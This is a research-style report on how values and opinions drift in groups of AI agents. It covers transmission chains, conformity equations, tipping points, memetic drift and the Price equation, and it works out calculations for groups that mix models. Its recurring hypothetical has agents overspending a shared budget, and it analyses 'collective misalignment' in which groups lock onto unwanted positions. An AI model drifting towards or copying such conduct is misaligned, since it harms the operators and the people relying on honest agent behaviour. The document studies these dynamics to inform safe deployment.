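The covariance is positive if the more stubborn learners tend to have higher μ, negative if they tend to have lower μ, and zero if stubbornness and values are unrelated. Diversity of values therefore moves the group's average away from the baseline only when the learners with one set of values are also more stubborn. This fits an earlier study, described by Navarro and colleagues, in which Ferdinand and Zuidema mixed learners with different but equally strong priors and found no systematic distortion.

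At each step, the chain closes a fraction λ̄ of the remaining distance to its end point. That fraction is 52% for strong learners alone, 23% for weak learners alone and 38% for the mixture. So in this model, mixing changes where the group ends up, but the group moves there at the average of the two types' speeds.

### More contact favours the stubborn

The amount of data passed between learners affects where the chain settles only when the learners differ. The table applies the formula to the same two types of learner when each learner receives 1, 10 or 100 sentences.

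| Sentences heard by each learner | Mixed chain settles at | Weak learners in it | Strong learners in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 59% | 11% |
| 10 | 27% | 36% | 17.5% |
| 100 | 22% | 23% | 21% |

With one sentence, the chain stays close to the 38% baseline and the two types remain far apart, but with a hundred sentences they are almost indistinguishable, mainly because the weak learners have moved. Navarro and colleagues found the same pattern in separate simulations with numerical judgments. This suggests that long shared transcripts may increase the influence of whichever model in a group of agents is hardest to move.

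A small minority can have a large effect. In another simulation, 95% of learners had no preference about the rule, and 5% had a Beta(100,1) prior strongly in favour of it. The average prior for the rule was about 52%, but the mixed chain followed the rule almost 80% of the time. The formula gives a rate of 78% if each learner sees 100 examples and 61% if each sees only ten. When the learners always chose the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling, nearly all had adopted the rule by the hundredth step.

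In these examples, however, the firmest learners all push the group in the same direction. Navarro and colleagues also simulated six versions of a population in which each learner had its own belief and degree of confidence. The spread of beliefs shrank in all six, but the average shifted substantially in only one, from 0 to 1.4. In that version, beliefs were skewed to one side and the most extreme learners were the most confident. When there were equally confident extremists on the other side, the two groups' effects on the average cancelled out. A mixed group with one very stubborn model may therefore be at more risk of drift than a group with two that disagree.

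Mixing can also affect some traits of the same learners more than others. In a simulation of people sorting objects into categories, Navarro and colleagues mixed learners who generalised narrowly with learners who generalised broadly. Mixing barely affected how strongly the learners preferred to group similar objects together, but it almost erased the differences in how evenly they split the objects. The researchers had not expected this. A test showing that mixing does not affect one value would therefore be weak evidence about its effect on another.

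### Jurors who listen and jurors who don't

Learners can also be stubborn because they place little trust in others. Navarro and colleagues imagine a jury of 12 taking a straw poll on a notepad. The paper is thin, so each juror can see the imprint of the previous juror's vote. "Goats" ignore it and vote for the plaintiff 40% of the time. "Sheep" have a prior of 60% for the plaintiff but treat the previous vote as strong evidence. In the 2017 version, sheep assume it is right 95% of the time.

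A sheep that sees a vote for the defendant votes for the plaintiff 7% of the time, and one that sees a vote for the plaintiff votes for the defendant 3% of the time. For goats, these chances are 40% and 60%. In a jury that is half sheep and half goats, the average chance of moving to the plaintiff is therefore (0.07 + 0.40)/2, or about 0.24, and the average chance of moving to the defendant is (0.03 + 0.60)/2, or about 0.32. In the long run, the plaintiff gets 0.24/(0.24 + 0.32), or about 43%, of the votes. That is close to the 40% the plaintiff would get from goats alone, even though half the jury are sheep, which favor the plaintiff.

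A jury made up only of sheep settles at about two-thirds, rather than at the shared prior of 60%, and in most simulations nearly all the sheep voted the same way. All the jurors heard the same trial, so a neighbour's vote is not new evidence, but each sheep treats it as if it were. Navarro and colleagues compare this with groupthink, since jurors who are individually unsure become overconfident as a group. Copies of one language model could easily make the same mistake, because a second copy's agreement adds little evidence if both have read the same documents.

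So a single-model group can drift beyond its starting lean even with no bad member. A few members who ignore the others can prevent this, but in the mixed jury they also pull the group towards their own opinion, whether or not that opinion is better.

### The same mechanism can protect a group

The formula doesn't depend on whether the stubborn type has good values. Suppose that "following the rule" in the main example means reporting one's spending honestly. Among their own type, the stubborn agents then report honestly 9% of the time and the easily moved agents 67% of the time. The mixed group settles at 27%, 11 points below the mixture baseline of 38%. Working with the stubborn agents lowers the easily moved agents' rate of honest reporting by 31 points.

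If the rule instead means taking more than one's share of the budget, the stubborn agents overspend 9% of the time among copies of themselves and the easily moved ones 67% of the time. The mixed group still settles at 27%, but this is now 11 points better than the baseline. In the mixed group, the easily moved agents overspend only 36% of the time.

In both cases, the mixed group falls between the two single-model groups, as it always will under this formula, because p is an average. An operator who knows which model behaves best would still do better to use only that one. If the operator can't choose, it matters most whether the well-behaved models are also the stubborn ones. In a workspace with one strong agent and nine weak ones, the formula gives 55%, compared with a baseline of 61%, so one strong agent helps noticeably but can't stop the group's drift alone.

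Navarro and colleagues' experiment with people shows the protective case. Shortly before the 2016 Australian election, they asked Australian students and American online workers who would be prime minister afterwards. The options were Malcolm Turnbull and Bill Shorten, who led the two main parties, and two retired politicians, John Howard and the former British prime minister Gordon Brown. In the main task, 320 participants first received a random recommendation from an imaginary friend who followed Australian politics closely but had been drinking.

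About 60% of the Americans followed the friend's advice. The Australians mostly ignored it, and 58% of their answers were for Turnbull. The researchers then built chains from these responses, linking each participant's answer to the response of someone who had received that answer as advice. In chains of Americans only, 42% of answers were for Brown, who couldn't stand in the election, and 30% were for Turnbull. With only 10 to 20% Australians in the chain, Turnbull became the most common answer. When Australians made up 90% of the chain, the Americans chose Turnbull 47% of the time.

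Here, the people who were hardest to sway also knew something about the subject, so their greater influence improved the answers. Being hard to sway and being knowledgeable probably often go together on factual questions, because knowledge tends to make people confident. The link is less obvious for values. A language model may keep refusing to overspend because its training made it firm on that point, or keep overspending because it makes little use of what the others write.

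The model also leaves out distrust, since its learners don't account for who produced the examples or why. Real agents might give less weight to a colleague who seems too sure of everything. Navarro and colleagues mention early work in which learners could judge whom to trust, and the population often split into subgroups that communicated only among themselves. Such a split would preserve the group's variety, but its better-behaved members could no longer correct the others.

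### Choosing whom to copy

In these chains, each learner hears from whoever happens to come before it, whereas agents in a workspace can read several colleagues and follow some more than others. *Model 16*, a chapter of an online tutorial on cultural evolution that reproduces the mixed chain in code, points out that such models contain no selection. It gives the example of germ theory, which replaced the more intuitive idea that bad air causes disease, a change that people's priors alone would not have predicted.

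Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson laid out much of the theory of selective copying in their 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*. Conformist copying means adopting the most common behaviour at a rate higher than its share of the population. Learners may also copy whoever seems most successful or has the most prestige, meaning the person others already defer to.

Conformist copying can appear even among identical Bayesian learners. In Smith (2009), *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, each learner hears examples from several teachers but assumes they all come from a single grammar. One setup had two grammars, and each example matched its speaker's grammar 95% of the time. If a learner hears two examples of one grammar and one of the other, the majority grammar is 19 times as likely to have produced all three. The learner picks that grammar over 90% of the time,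 although only 67% of the examples support it.

In Smith's model, a population with one teacher per learner settled at its prior of 60% for the favoured grammar. When learners had three examples from different teachers, that grammar ended up with 98% of the population, or with very little if it began below about 45%, so the starting numbers decided which grammar won. All the learners were alike, so these results don't test mixing, but they suggest that in a mixed group where agents follow the majority, it may matter a great deal which AI model has the most copies.

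The effect of copying successful agents depends on what counts as success. In *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman, 2025), success meant having accurate beliefs, and learning selectively from successful predecessors partly made up for poor communication. In the workspace, an agent that takes more than its share of the budget may finish more tasks. Agents that copy high performers would then copy the overspending too.

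In Roytburg and Ippolito's mixed networks, an agent's underlying model affected how many comments its posts received, so prestige may depend partly on the model. Posts that get more attention aren't necessarily imitated more, but agents have to read a post before they can copy it.

### Counting the effect of selection

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, shows how selective copying changes a population's average. Let zᵢ be 1 if agent i behaves harmfully and 0 if it doesn't, and let cᵢ be the number of agents that copy it in the next round. Let Δzᵢ be the average difference between agent i's conduct and that of its copiers. Then

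Δz̄ = Cov(cᵢ, zᵢ)/c̄ + E(cᵢΔzᵢ)/c̄

where a bar or E means an average over the agents. The first term is selection: the average rises if agents that behave harmfully attract more copiers. The second term is the change that happens during copying itself, for instance because the copier's own training pulls it back.

Suppose 10 of 100 agents behave harmfully and attract 1.2 copiers each, while the others attract one each. If copying is exact, 12 of the 102 agents in the next round are harmful, so the harmful share rises from 10% to 11.8%, a gain of about 1.8 points. In the equation, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, and dividing it by the average of 1.02 copiers per agent gives the same gain, 0.0176. If the advantage persists, harmful agents make up about half of the population after 12 rounds.

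A modest amount of correction would stop this. If 15% of the agents that copy harmful conduct drop it straight away, the second term is −0.15 × 0.12/1.02, or −0.0176, and the two terms cancel exactly. Whether harmful conduct spreads can therefore depend on a small difference between how attractive it looks and how strongly each new agent's own leanings resist it. When the two effects cancel, the group average stays flat, so someone tracking only the average would miss both.

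Selection also depends on variety within the group. With two kinds of conduct, the covariance is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the share of harmful agents. This is zero if all the agents behave alike and largest if they are evenly divided. Selection therefore cannot change a group of copies that behave identically, even if every copy would readily imitate a bad example. Real copies differ somewhat through chance, memory or assigned roles, but a group of different models will often start with more variety.

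More variety can speed up change in either direction. If the same ten harmful agents each attracted 20% fewer copiers than the other agents, their share would fall by about 1.8 percentage points in the first round. A mixed group could improve faster than any group of identical models if its members copy good conduct, or get worse faster if they copy whoever gets ahead.

The earlier result for mixed chains has the same form as the selection term, with stubbornness in place of the number of copiers. In both cases, a type's values spread when others move towards it more than it moves towards them.

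### Chains of language models

Researchers have run transmission chains with language models since at least 2024. In these experiments, the models' weights stay fixed, and each agent sees only the text that the previous one produced. (*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* mentions that similar dynamics appear when learners are retrained at each step.)

In the best-known early example, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a text written by a person to one agent, passed the agent's version to the next, and continued for 50 steps. The agents had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers used 20 starting texts and six models, including GPT-4o-mini and several sizes of Llama and Mistral models. Each chain used only one model. They measured each text's length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity (rude or disrespectful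 language).

They wanted to know whether the chains had attractors, end points towards which texts move from many different starting points. For each model and task, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the final text from the same property of the first:

final = I + k × initial

If k is near 0, the starting text makes almost no difference and the attractor is strong. The attractor is at the value that the line maps to itself, I/(1 − k). Open-ended tasks produced stronger attractors than rephrasing did, and toxicity had stronger attractors than length. The texts after many steps often differed significantly from those after the first step, so a test of single replies would have missed part of the change.

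This is roughly what the theory predicts for single-model groups. Perez and colleagues avoid assuming that language models have priors as people do, but in the simple model above, the attractor's position corresponds to μ and k corresponds to (1 − λ)⁵⁰. A stubbornness (λ) of 0.01 would leave 61% of the initial difference after 50 steps, while 0.1 would leave about 0.5%. The method can therefore detect a weak pull, but it can't easily distinguish a moderately stubborn model from a very stubborn one, and that difference would determine the outcome of a mixed chain.

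A more direct way to estimate λ is to change what an agent reads and measure how far its next answer follows. If Qwen3-8B simply took a weighted average of its own view and its peers', Liu and colleagues' figure of 0.56 for the model would correspond to a λ of about 0.44.

Other early work looked at behavior as well as wording. According to the literature review in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied how cooperation evolves in chains of language models. Cooperation is closer to a value than text length is, and unlike a rephrasing task, it involves a conflict of interest.

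Newer chain experiments have mostly used one model at a time. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) does so on purpose and gives every agent in a chain the same instruction, so that any pattern must come from repetition and not from differences between agents. This is a sensible way to isolate repetition, but it can't show whose values spread when agents differ.

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, come closest to a mixed chain. They had models rephrase a sentence 50 times in a row, starting from the first sentence of a book, film script or news article. When a model always chose its most likely next word, it usually fell into a short loop. Given the same sentence, Qwen2.5-7B alternated between saying that "we" begin and that "we" start with a prologue, while Llama-3.1-8B switched between a story that "commences" and a narrative that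 "begins". The models evidently have different attractors, even for wording this trivial. With some randomness in word choice, the chains took longer to repeat themselves and produced many more distinct sentences.

In one test, Geng and colleagues alternated between GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Some sentences kept recurring even though the model changed at each step. The test counted distinct sentences and didn't measure which model's habits influenced the text more, so it can't confirm or refute the stubbornness formula. It also didn't involve values.

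A proper test would use two models with different attractors for some value, such as how strongly a text endorses honesty. It would run each model's chain alone, estimate λ from single steps, and then alternate the models at random. If the theory holds, the mixed chain should settle at the stubbornness-weighted average rather than at the mixture baseline. The chains need only prompts, so the experiment would take fairly little compute.

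## Conformity and tipping points in mixed groups

In Smith's simulations, learners who followed the majority could end up with either grammar, depending on how common each one was at the start. Groups of language models can behave the same way. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly nine models follow a majority and used the results to predict when a group will keep an opinion that its members lean against. Each group used only one model, but the equation behind the predictions is simple enough to extend to mixed groups.

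Each group had 50 agents, and each agent supported one of two opposing opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the opinions the other 49 supported, and asked it to choose which opinion to support. The agents gave no arguments, had no memory, and were not shown their own previous choice. The study covered 100 pairs of opinions, most political or social and a few trivial, such as cats and dogs.

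### How an agent responds to a majority

Let m be the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support opinion B. It is 1 if everyone supports A, −1 if everyone supports B and 0 if the group is evenly split. For almost every model and pair of opinions, the probability that an agent chose A fitted the same curve:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through 0 at 0. The conformity strength, β, measures how sharply an agent's choice follows the majority it sees. If β is 0, the agent picks at random, regardless of what the others support. The bias, h, is the agent's own lean, positive towards A and negative towards B. It uses the same scale as m, so an agent with h = 0.1 is undecided when m is −0.1, where B leads by 55% to 45%.

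Suppose A is asking before spending from the common budget, B is spending freely, and agents have β = 2 and h = 0.1. An agent's own lean then matters mainly when the others are divided. An agent that sees an even split asks 60% of the time, but this rises to 92% if three-quarters of the others ask and falls to 17% if only a quarter do.

### When a group gets stuck

If each agent chooses A with probability P(m), the group's average opinion moves towards 2P(m) − 1. The group therefore settles where

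m = tanh[β(m + h)]

With β = 2 and h = 0.1, this equation has three solutions, at about 0.97, −0.20 and −0.93. The middle one is unstable, because a group slightly above or below it moves further away. So if more than about 40% of the agents ask at the start, nearly all of them end up asking. If fewer do, nearly all end up spending freely, even though every agent leans towards asking.

De Marzo and colleagues call this second outcome collective misalignment, meaning that the group has ended up on the opposite side from the one it would reach from an even split. That side isn't necessarily worse by human standards. If the agents' shared lean is towards something harmful, getting stuck on the other side is good.

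A group can get stuck only if conformity is strong enough and bias weak enough. The boundary lies where the unstable solution meets one of the stable ones and both disappear. At that point the curve just touches the line on which m reproduces itself, so its slope there is 1, which gives m² = 1 − 1/β. Putting this back into the equation gives the largest bias at which a group can still get stuck:

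h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) · artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The boundary is about 0.05 for β = 1.2, 0.14 for β = 1.5, 0.27 for β = 2 and 0.43 for β = 3. If β is 1 or less, the group always returns to the side it leans towards.

More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell inside this boundary for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about 30% for ChatGPT (GPT-5 mini). Groups could get stuck on these pairs, but the percentages don't measure how often they do. In one example, Gemma 3 27B groups that started evenly split consistently settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When about 90% of the agents started with "biological sex classification", virtually all groups stayed with it. On the energy question, Gemma 3 27B groups always returned to "renewable energy". Llama 3.1 8B groups did not get stuck on either side of the gender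 question.

The researchers also tested the boundary directly by starting groups with 95% of the agents on the side they leaned against. The boundary did fairly well at separating the groups that stayed on that side from those that returned to the side they favored. Five different prompts produced the same type of curve, but β and h shifted enough to move some pairs across the boundary, so the exact shares probably depend on the prompt's wording.

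Larger models tended to conform more. In three families with two sizes each, the larger model had the higher β on most opinion pairs, although the difference was large only for Qwen 2.5. De Marzo and colleagues suggest that more capable models are better at taking into account the opinions listed in their prompt. If so, groups of more capable models could get stuck on one opinion more easily.

### After outside pressure ends

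Agents that join a group temporarily can also move it to the other side. De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, then removed them. On the gender question, 35 stubborn agents moved a group of 50, and the group stayed on its new side after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents moved the group only while they were present.

Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis, and it occurs here even though no agent remembers anything. Each agent reads the others' current opinions and repeats the majority view, which keeps that view in the majority. Resetting agents one at a time would therefore do little good. In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.1, about two of the 50 agents in a stuck group ask before spending, and someone would have to switch about 18 more at once to bring the group past its tipping point.

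Tipping points also differ between models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) measured them in a naming game, in which pairs of agents try to agree on a name for something. Once a single-model group had settled on a name, the researchers added committed agents that always used a different name. For two models, the group switched when 20% of the agents were committed. Five models needed 30% or more, and two never switched at any share tested. The study's figure for people is 25%.

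### Extending the equation to a mixed group

De Marzo and colleagues did not mix models, so the calculation in this subsection is this report's own. It assumes that each model keeps the β and h that it shows among copies of itself. If wₖ is the share of agents that run on model k, a mixed group settles where

m = Σ wₖ · tanh[βₖ(m + hₖ)]

The table applies this to groups made up of equal numbers of two models. "Baseline" is the mixture baseline.

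| Models | Start | First model alone | Second model alone | Baseline | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 and 0.5, both with h = 0.1 | Even split | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| β = 2 and 0.5, both with h = 0.1 | m = −0.9 | −0.93 | 0.10 | −0.42 | 0.62 |
| β = 2 for both, h = 0.1 and −0.4 | Even split | 0.97 | −0.99 | −0.01 | −0.97 |
| β = 2 for both, h = 0.2 and −0.2 | Even split | 0.98 | −0.98 | 0 | 0.94 or −0.94 |

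In the first two rows, the models lean the same way but one conforms much less. A group of only strong conformers can get stuck at −0.93. If weak conformers replace half of them, the group ends at 0.62 wherever it starts. The weak conformers partly ignore the majority, so some of them keep choosing to ask, which is enough to bring the others back. To keep the group from getting stuck, about 36% of it, or 18 of 50 agents, would have to be weak conformers.

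The second row also differs from the stubbornness-weighted average, which always places a mixed group between its single-model groups. Here the mixed group ends above both. But mixing helps only when the group starts badly. From an even split, the strong conformers alone would have reached 0.97, with almost 99% of agents asking before they spend, compared with 81% in the mixed group. An operator who is confident of a good start would therefore do better with strong conformers alone.

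In the third row, both models conform strongly, but the second leans more heavily towards spending freely than the first leans towards asking. The half-and-half group settles near −0.97. Agents on the first model end at −0.94, whereas they would have ended at 0.97 among copies of themselves. If the group started evenly split between asking and spending freely, 12 of its 50 agents running on the second model would be enough to move it towards spending freely. The half-and-half group would instead settle near 0.82 if more than about 73% of its agents asked at the start.

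The last row has two models with equal and opposite biases. The average result is 0, but the group doesn't settle there, since an even split is unstable. It moves to one side or the other by chance, and half of the agents then act against their own bias.

### Do real models lean the same way?

The row that best matches a real mixed group depends on how similar the models' biases are. De Marzo and colleagues correlated the models' values of h across the opinion pairs. Most correlations were positive, and they were stronger within a family than between providers. The two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, had intermediate correlations with the open ones. The researchers attribute the overlap to similar training text and similar goals in alignment training.

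On most of these topics, a real mixture is probably closer to the first two rows, where the models share a lean, than to the third. The models also differ in β, as the first two rows require. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had lower values than the larger models, so adding some Llama agents to a stuck group of Gemma 3 27B agents might free it. However, this would mean adding weaker models, and the effect would shrink if all the models in a group conformed strongly.

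Models whose leans correlate positively across 100 topics can still lean in opposite directions on some of them, and an operator may care most about one of those. If every model instead leans towards the same harmful option, none of them will pull the group back, and removing the trap only makes that option easier to reach. Correlated errors cause the same problem.

### Larger groups leave less to chance

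So far the equation has described groups large enough for chance to average out. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of group size using a naming game with two possible words. Randomly paired agents each chose a word, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. To simulate very large groups, the researchers calculated in advance how likely a model was to choose each word given each possible memory. They tested only single-model groups and left mixed groups for future work.

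When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of a hundred 98% and groups of a thousand 100%. Above some size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was as small as 2 for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another.

Groups sometimes settle on a different word from the one their agents prefer individually. Interaction sometimes strengthened an existing preference, but it also created preferences in models that had none and reversed others. Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" before they interacted, yet groups of six or more tended towards "gay". The four models had almost identical individual preferences between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his". So two models with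 similar preferences when tested alone may still pull a mixed group in opposite directions. It seems safer to estimate h from how a model responds to other agents than from its answers alone.

Larger groups seemed slightly easier to trap in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments too. As groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, β tended to stay the same or rise, while the bias tended to shrink. A pilot with ten agents might therefore miss a problem that appears reliably in a group of a thousand.

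However, Flint and colleagues found that large groups of Llama agents never settled on either word for two of the pairs, "old"/"young" and "less"/"more". *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reused these pairs and found that giving each agent a fixed set of neighbours restored agreement in the two network types where agents had the most similar numbers of neighbours. Agreement disappeared again when each agent kept the same number of neighbours but the neighbours were no longer fixed. Whether a group agrees can therefore depend on who reads whom, as well as on which models are present.

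### Chance or bias?

A group can agree by luck or because of its members' biases, and the two kinds of agreement can look the same. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) presents a simple model for telling them apart. Tanaka calls the random kind of change memetic drift, by analogy with genetic drift, in which a gene becomes common through luck rather than usefulness. "Drift" here means random movement, which may or may not be away from good values.

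In Tanaka's model, each agent holds a probability for each possible label. A randomly chosen speaker picks a label according to its probabilities, and a randomly chosen listener then updates from its old belief x to

x′ = (1 − α)x + αy

where y is 1 for the label it heard and 0 for the others, and α is how far one message moves the listener. In the terms of the earlier chains, α is 1 minus the agent's stubbornness. If α is 0.2 and a listener is evenly divided between two labels, hearing one of them raises its probability to 60%. The listener is then more likely to say that label to someone else. One random choice can spread in this way until everyone agrees, although nobody favoured the label to begin with.

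Now give every speaker a slight bias, h, towards one of two labels. (This h tilts what a speaker says, so its values aren't comparable with those above.) If each message contains b labels and the group has N agents, the favoured label wins with a probability of roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−Γ)), where Γ = bNh/α

With α = 0.2, b = 1 and h = 0.005, a group of 8 agents has Γ = 0.2, and the favoured label wins about 55% of the time. With 40 agents it wins 73% of the time, and with 800 it wins practically always. The outcome shifts from depending mostly on chance to depending mostly on bias at around α/(b|h|) agents, which is 40 here.

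Tanaka found this pattern in groups of GPT-4o agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat". The choice varied from run to run in groups of 8, while groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat". With neutral labels, the number of interactions before agreement grew roughly with the square of the group's size for both GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. *Memetic Drift in Multi-Agent LLMs*, a version of this work at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, also tested a choice between budget plans labelled with neutral codes. Its main warning is that agreement alone doesn't show whether a group has reasoned, followed a bias or been lucky.

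These groups also each used a single model. The formula suggests that a mixed group's behavior would depend roughly on the average bias of its models. A large group would be predictable if its models leaned the same way, but opposite biases would partly cancel out, making the outcome more random. Such a group could still become unanimous, as in the last row of the table, but repeating the run might give the opposite answer. One good run of a mixed group is therefore weak evidence that the next will go well.

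### Whose convention wins when models are mixed

*Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also used a naming game, but with mixed models. Most groups had 24 agents, eight each on a large, a medium and a small model from one family. The labels were meaningless strings such as "fmhja". Each agent remembered the last 20 labels it had heard. At the start, the researchers filled each agent's memory with a label assigned to its model, so the label that took over showed which model had the most influence.

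In all seven families, the strongest model's label won most often. With only two models per group, GPT-5's label beat GPT-5 mini's in 67% of runs, and Claude Opus 5's beat Claude Haiku 4.5's in 81%. The labels of three similarly sized models from the Gemma and Qwen lines won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, close to the one-third expected by chance. So more capable models had more influence, but lineage alone gave no model a clear advantage.

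Conformity is also part of the explanation. Minegishi and colleagues estimated how strongly each model exaggerates the majority in its own memory. If one label makes up 60% of an agent's memory, an agent that doesn't exaggerate outputs that label 60% of the time. They estimated that the smallest Gemma 4 model would output it 72% of the time and the largest 77%. Since the agents began with memories full of their own label, the larger models kept repeating it for longer while the smaller ones switched.

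This can be reconciled with De Marzo and colleagues' finding that larger models conform more, because the agents in the two studies read different things. In De Marzo and colleagues' groups, an agent sees only what the others support, so strong conformity means going along with them. In the naming game, an agent's memory is at first full of its own label, so strong conformity initially means keeping that label. A large model might therefore lead the other agents in a workspace if it keeps long notes of its own, and follow them if it reads only a shared transcript, though neither study tested this.

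The naming game is direct evidence about influence in mixed groups, but not about value drift, because its labels have no meaning. The study also didn't compare the mixed groups with a single-model baseline. The strongest model's influence protects the group only if that model also behaves well, as with stubborn learners in a chain.

### Does the equation hold for written messages?

Agents in a workspace usually give reasons, not just a label. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, fitted a similar equation to agents that exchanged short written messages. Most of their groups used one model, but one experiment had 64 agents, half on GPT-5.6-sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On political statements left out of the fitting, the equation predicted the agents' next opinions with a balanced accuracy of 82%, compared with 50% for copying each agent's current opinion. It worked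 about equally well for both models. This is encouraging for extending the equation to mixed groups, though the main results don't show whether the mixed group moved further than single-model groups would have.

De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, found a case in which conformity hardly mattered. Agents on a grid each saw the "yes" or "no" of their four nearest neighbours and then chose their own answer. Each group consisted of copies of one of three small models. The groups often reached near-total agreement, but mostly because the copies shared a strong preference for one answer. For Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest randomness setting, the results correspond to β = 1.4 and h = 2 in De Marzo and colleagues' equation. With these values, an agent would choose its preferred answer about 94% of the time even if all four neighbours chose the other one.

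If every model behaved like this, mixing would change very little. The agents on each model would keep their own view, and the group would end near its mixture baseline. Correction and contagion both require agents to respond to each other. An experiment that finds no effect from mixing may have used models or questions for which bias is much stronger than conformity.

### How fast mixed groups agree

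Two studies that compared mixed with single-model groups found that the mixed ones took longer to agree. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varied the numbers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o agents in groups of seven, on questions with right answers. The mixed groups' accuracy depended on which model prevailed. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) also reports more lopsided influence between models in mixed groups.

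One possible reason is that agents give more weight to opinions from agents running on the same model. In a different set-up in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, a central agent received input from two branches, one running on the same model as the central agent and one on a different model. The central agent seemed more receptive to reasons that resembled its own. The mixed equation assumes that agents treat every opinion alike, so it may overstate how easily one model sways another when they exchange arguments.

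A mixed group can take longer to agree without ending up somewhere better. In the third row of the table, the mixed group takes about 3.0 rounds to go from an even split to 90% of agents on one side, where a round is one update per agent on average. Groups made up of only one of the models take about 2.9 and 1.9 rounds. Half of the mixed group's agents still end up on the side they would have rejected among copies of themselves.

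## How far single-model groups drift, and which models give way

Predicting what a mixed group will do requires measuring how far a group of each model's copies drifts and how readily an agent running each model follows the others. The drift of the copies gives the mixture baseline, and the readiness to follow determines which model's values prevail in a transmission chain. Researchers have measured both for a fair number of models, but mostly in groups of copies and often on questions that have little to do with values.

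### Groups of copies end up on one side

Fadel and colleagues ran their discussions on three small open models. Each group had 25 personas, such as a nurse, a factory worker and a retiree, and began with 12 agents on each side of the topic and one neutral. In some runs every agent read all the others, and in the rest each agent read only six or seven others. The table shows how much variance the average group lost over ten rounds, next to the loss in the solo controls.

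| Model | Alone | Reading all 24 others | Reading about six, in a ring | Reading about seven, in two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 89% | 76% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B | 51% | 98% | 68% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 71% | 67% | 69% |

Of the 108 groups, 21 ended with every agent at the same extreme of the scale, and in another 32 one side disappeared. If agents had simply averaged what they read, a balanced group would have settled near neutral. Solo agents became milder, with their average distance from neutral falling from 0.70 to 0.60. So the pull towards an extreme came from discussion, at least for these models.

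Repeats of the same discussion often ended differently. Fadel and colleagues sorted the final states into five classes, from full consensus to no loss beyond the solo control. All three repeats fell in the same class for only 8 of the 36 combinations of model, topic and network. A single run of a single-model group is therefore a poor baseline for judging a mixed group.

The researchers also tried three changes to the prompts. The first had each agent write a private answer and reminded it to lean on its own view. The second had each agent reason from the everyday concerns of its role. The third, which was the most effective, removed names, merged near-identical arguments, and let an agent change its position only if it moved in the same direction regardless of which side's arguments came first. With this change, 5 runs fell into the one-sided classes, compared with 53 without it, and the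 groups ended up more moderate. But all three changes mostly delayed the loss of variance instead of preventing it. In the ordinary groups, 62% to 69% of the loss happened by the second round, so an operator who wants independent judgments should collect them before the agents read each other's answers.

Drift is not always this large. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, personas talked in pairs and kept a written memory of each conversation, and few later drifted from the values they expressed in the first two conversations. But more than half had already failed to express their assigned values in those two conversations, so much of the pull towards the model's own tendencies may have come before drift was measured. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026), interaction also explained little of the drift in one model, GPT-4.1-mini.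 Its scores on a short personality questionnaire shifted by 0.50 with interaction and 0.39 without it in one scenario, and by 0.70 either way in another.

### Which models keep their side

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues compared six larger commercial models. They gave five of them a test that separates the effect of discussion fairly well from changes agents make on their own. Five agents had personas strongly in favour of electric-car subsidies and five strongly against. The agents either discussed the issue for 20 rounds or only answered the questionnaire 20 times. Without discussion, every agent on all five models stayed on its original side.

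| Model | Displacement without discussion | Displacement with discussion | Agents that kept their side in discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.11 | 0.17 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.16 | 0.33 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 60% |

These figures can serve as a baseline for mixed groups. For a group of five GPT-4.1 agents and five Claude Opus 5 agents, the baseline would be a displacement of 0.335, with 80% of agents keeping their side. If a real mixture of the two did better, contact between different models would have helped. But the figures come from only three to five discussions per model, so a small improvement would be hard to detect.

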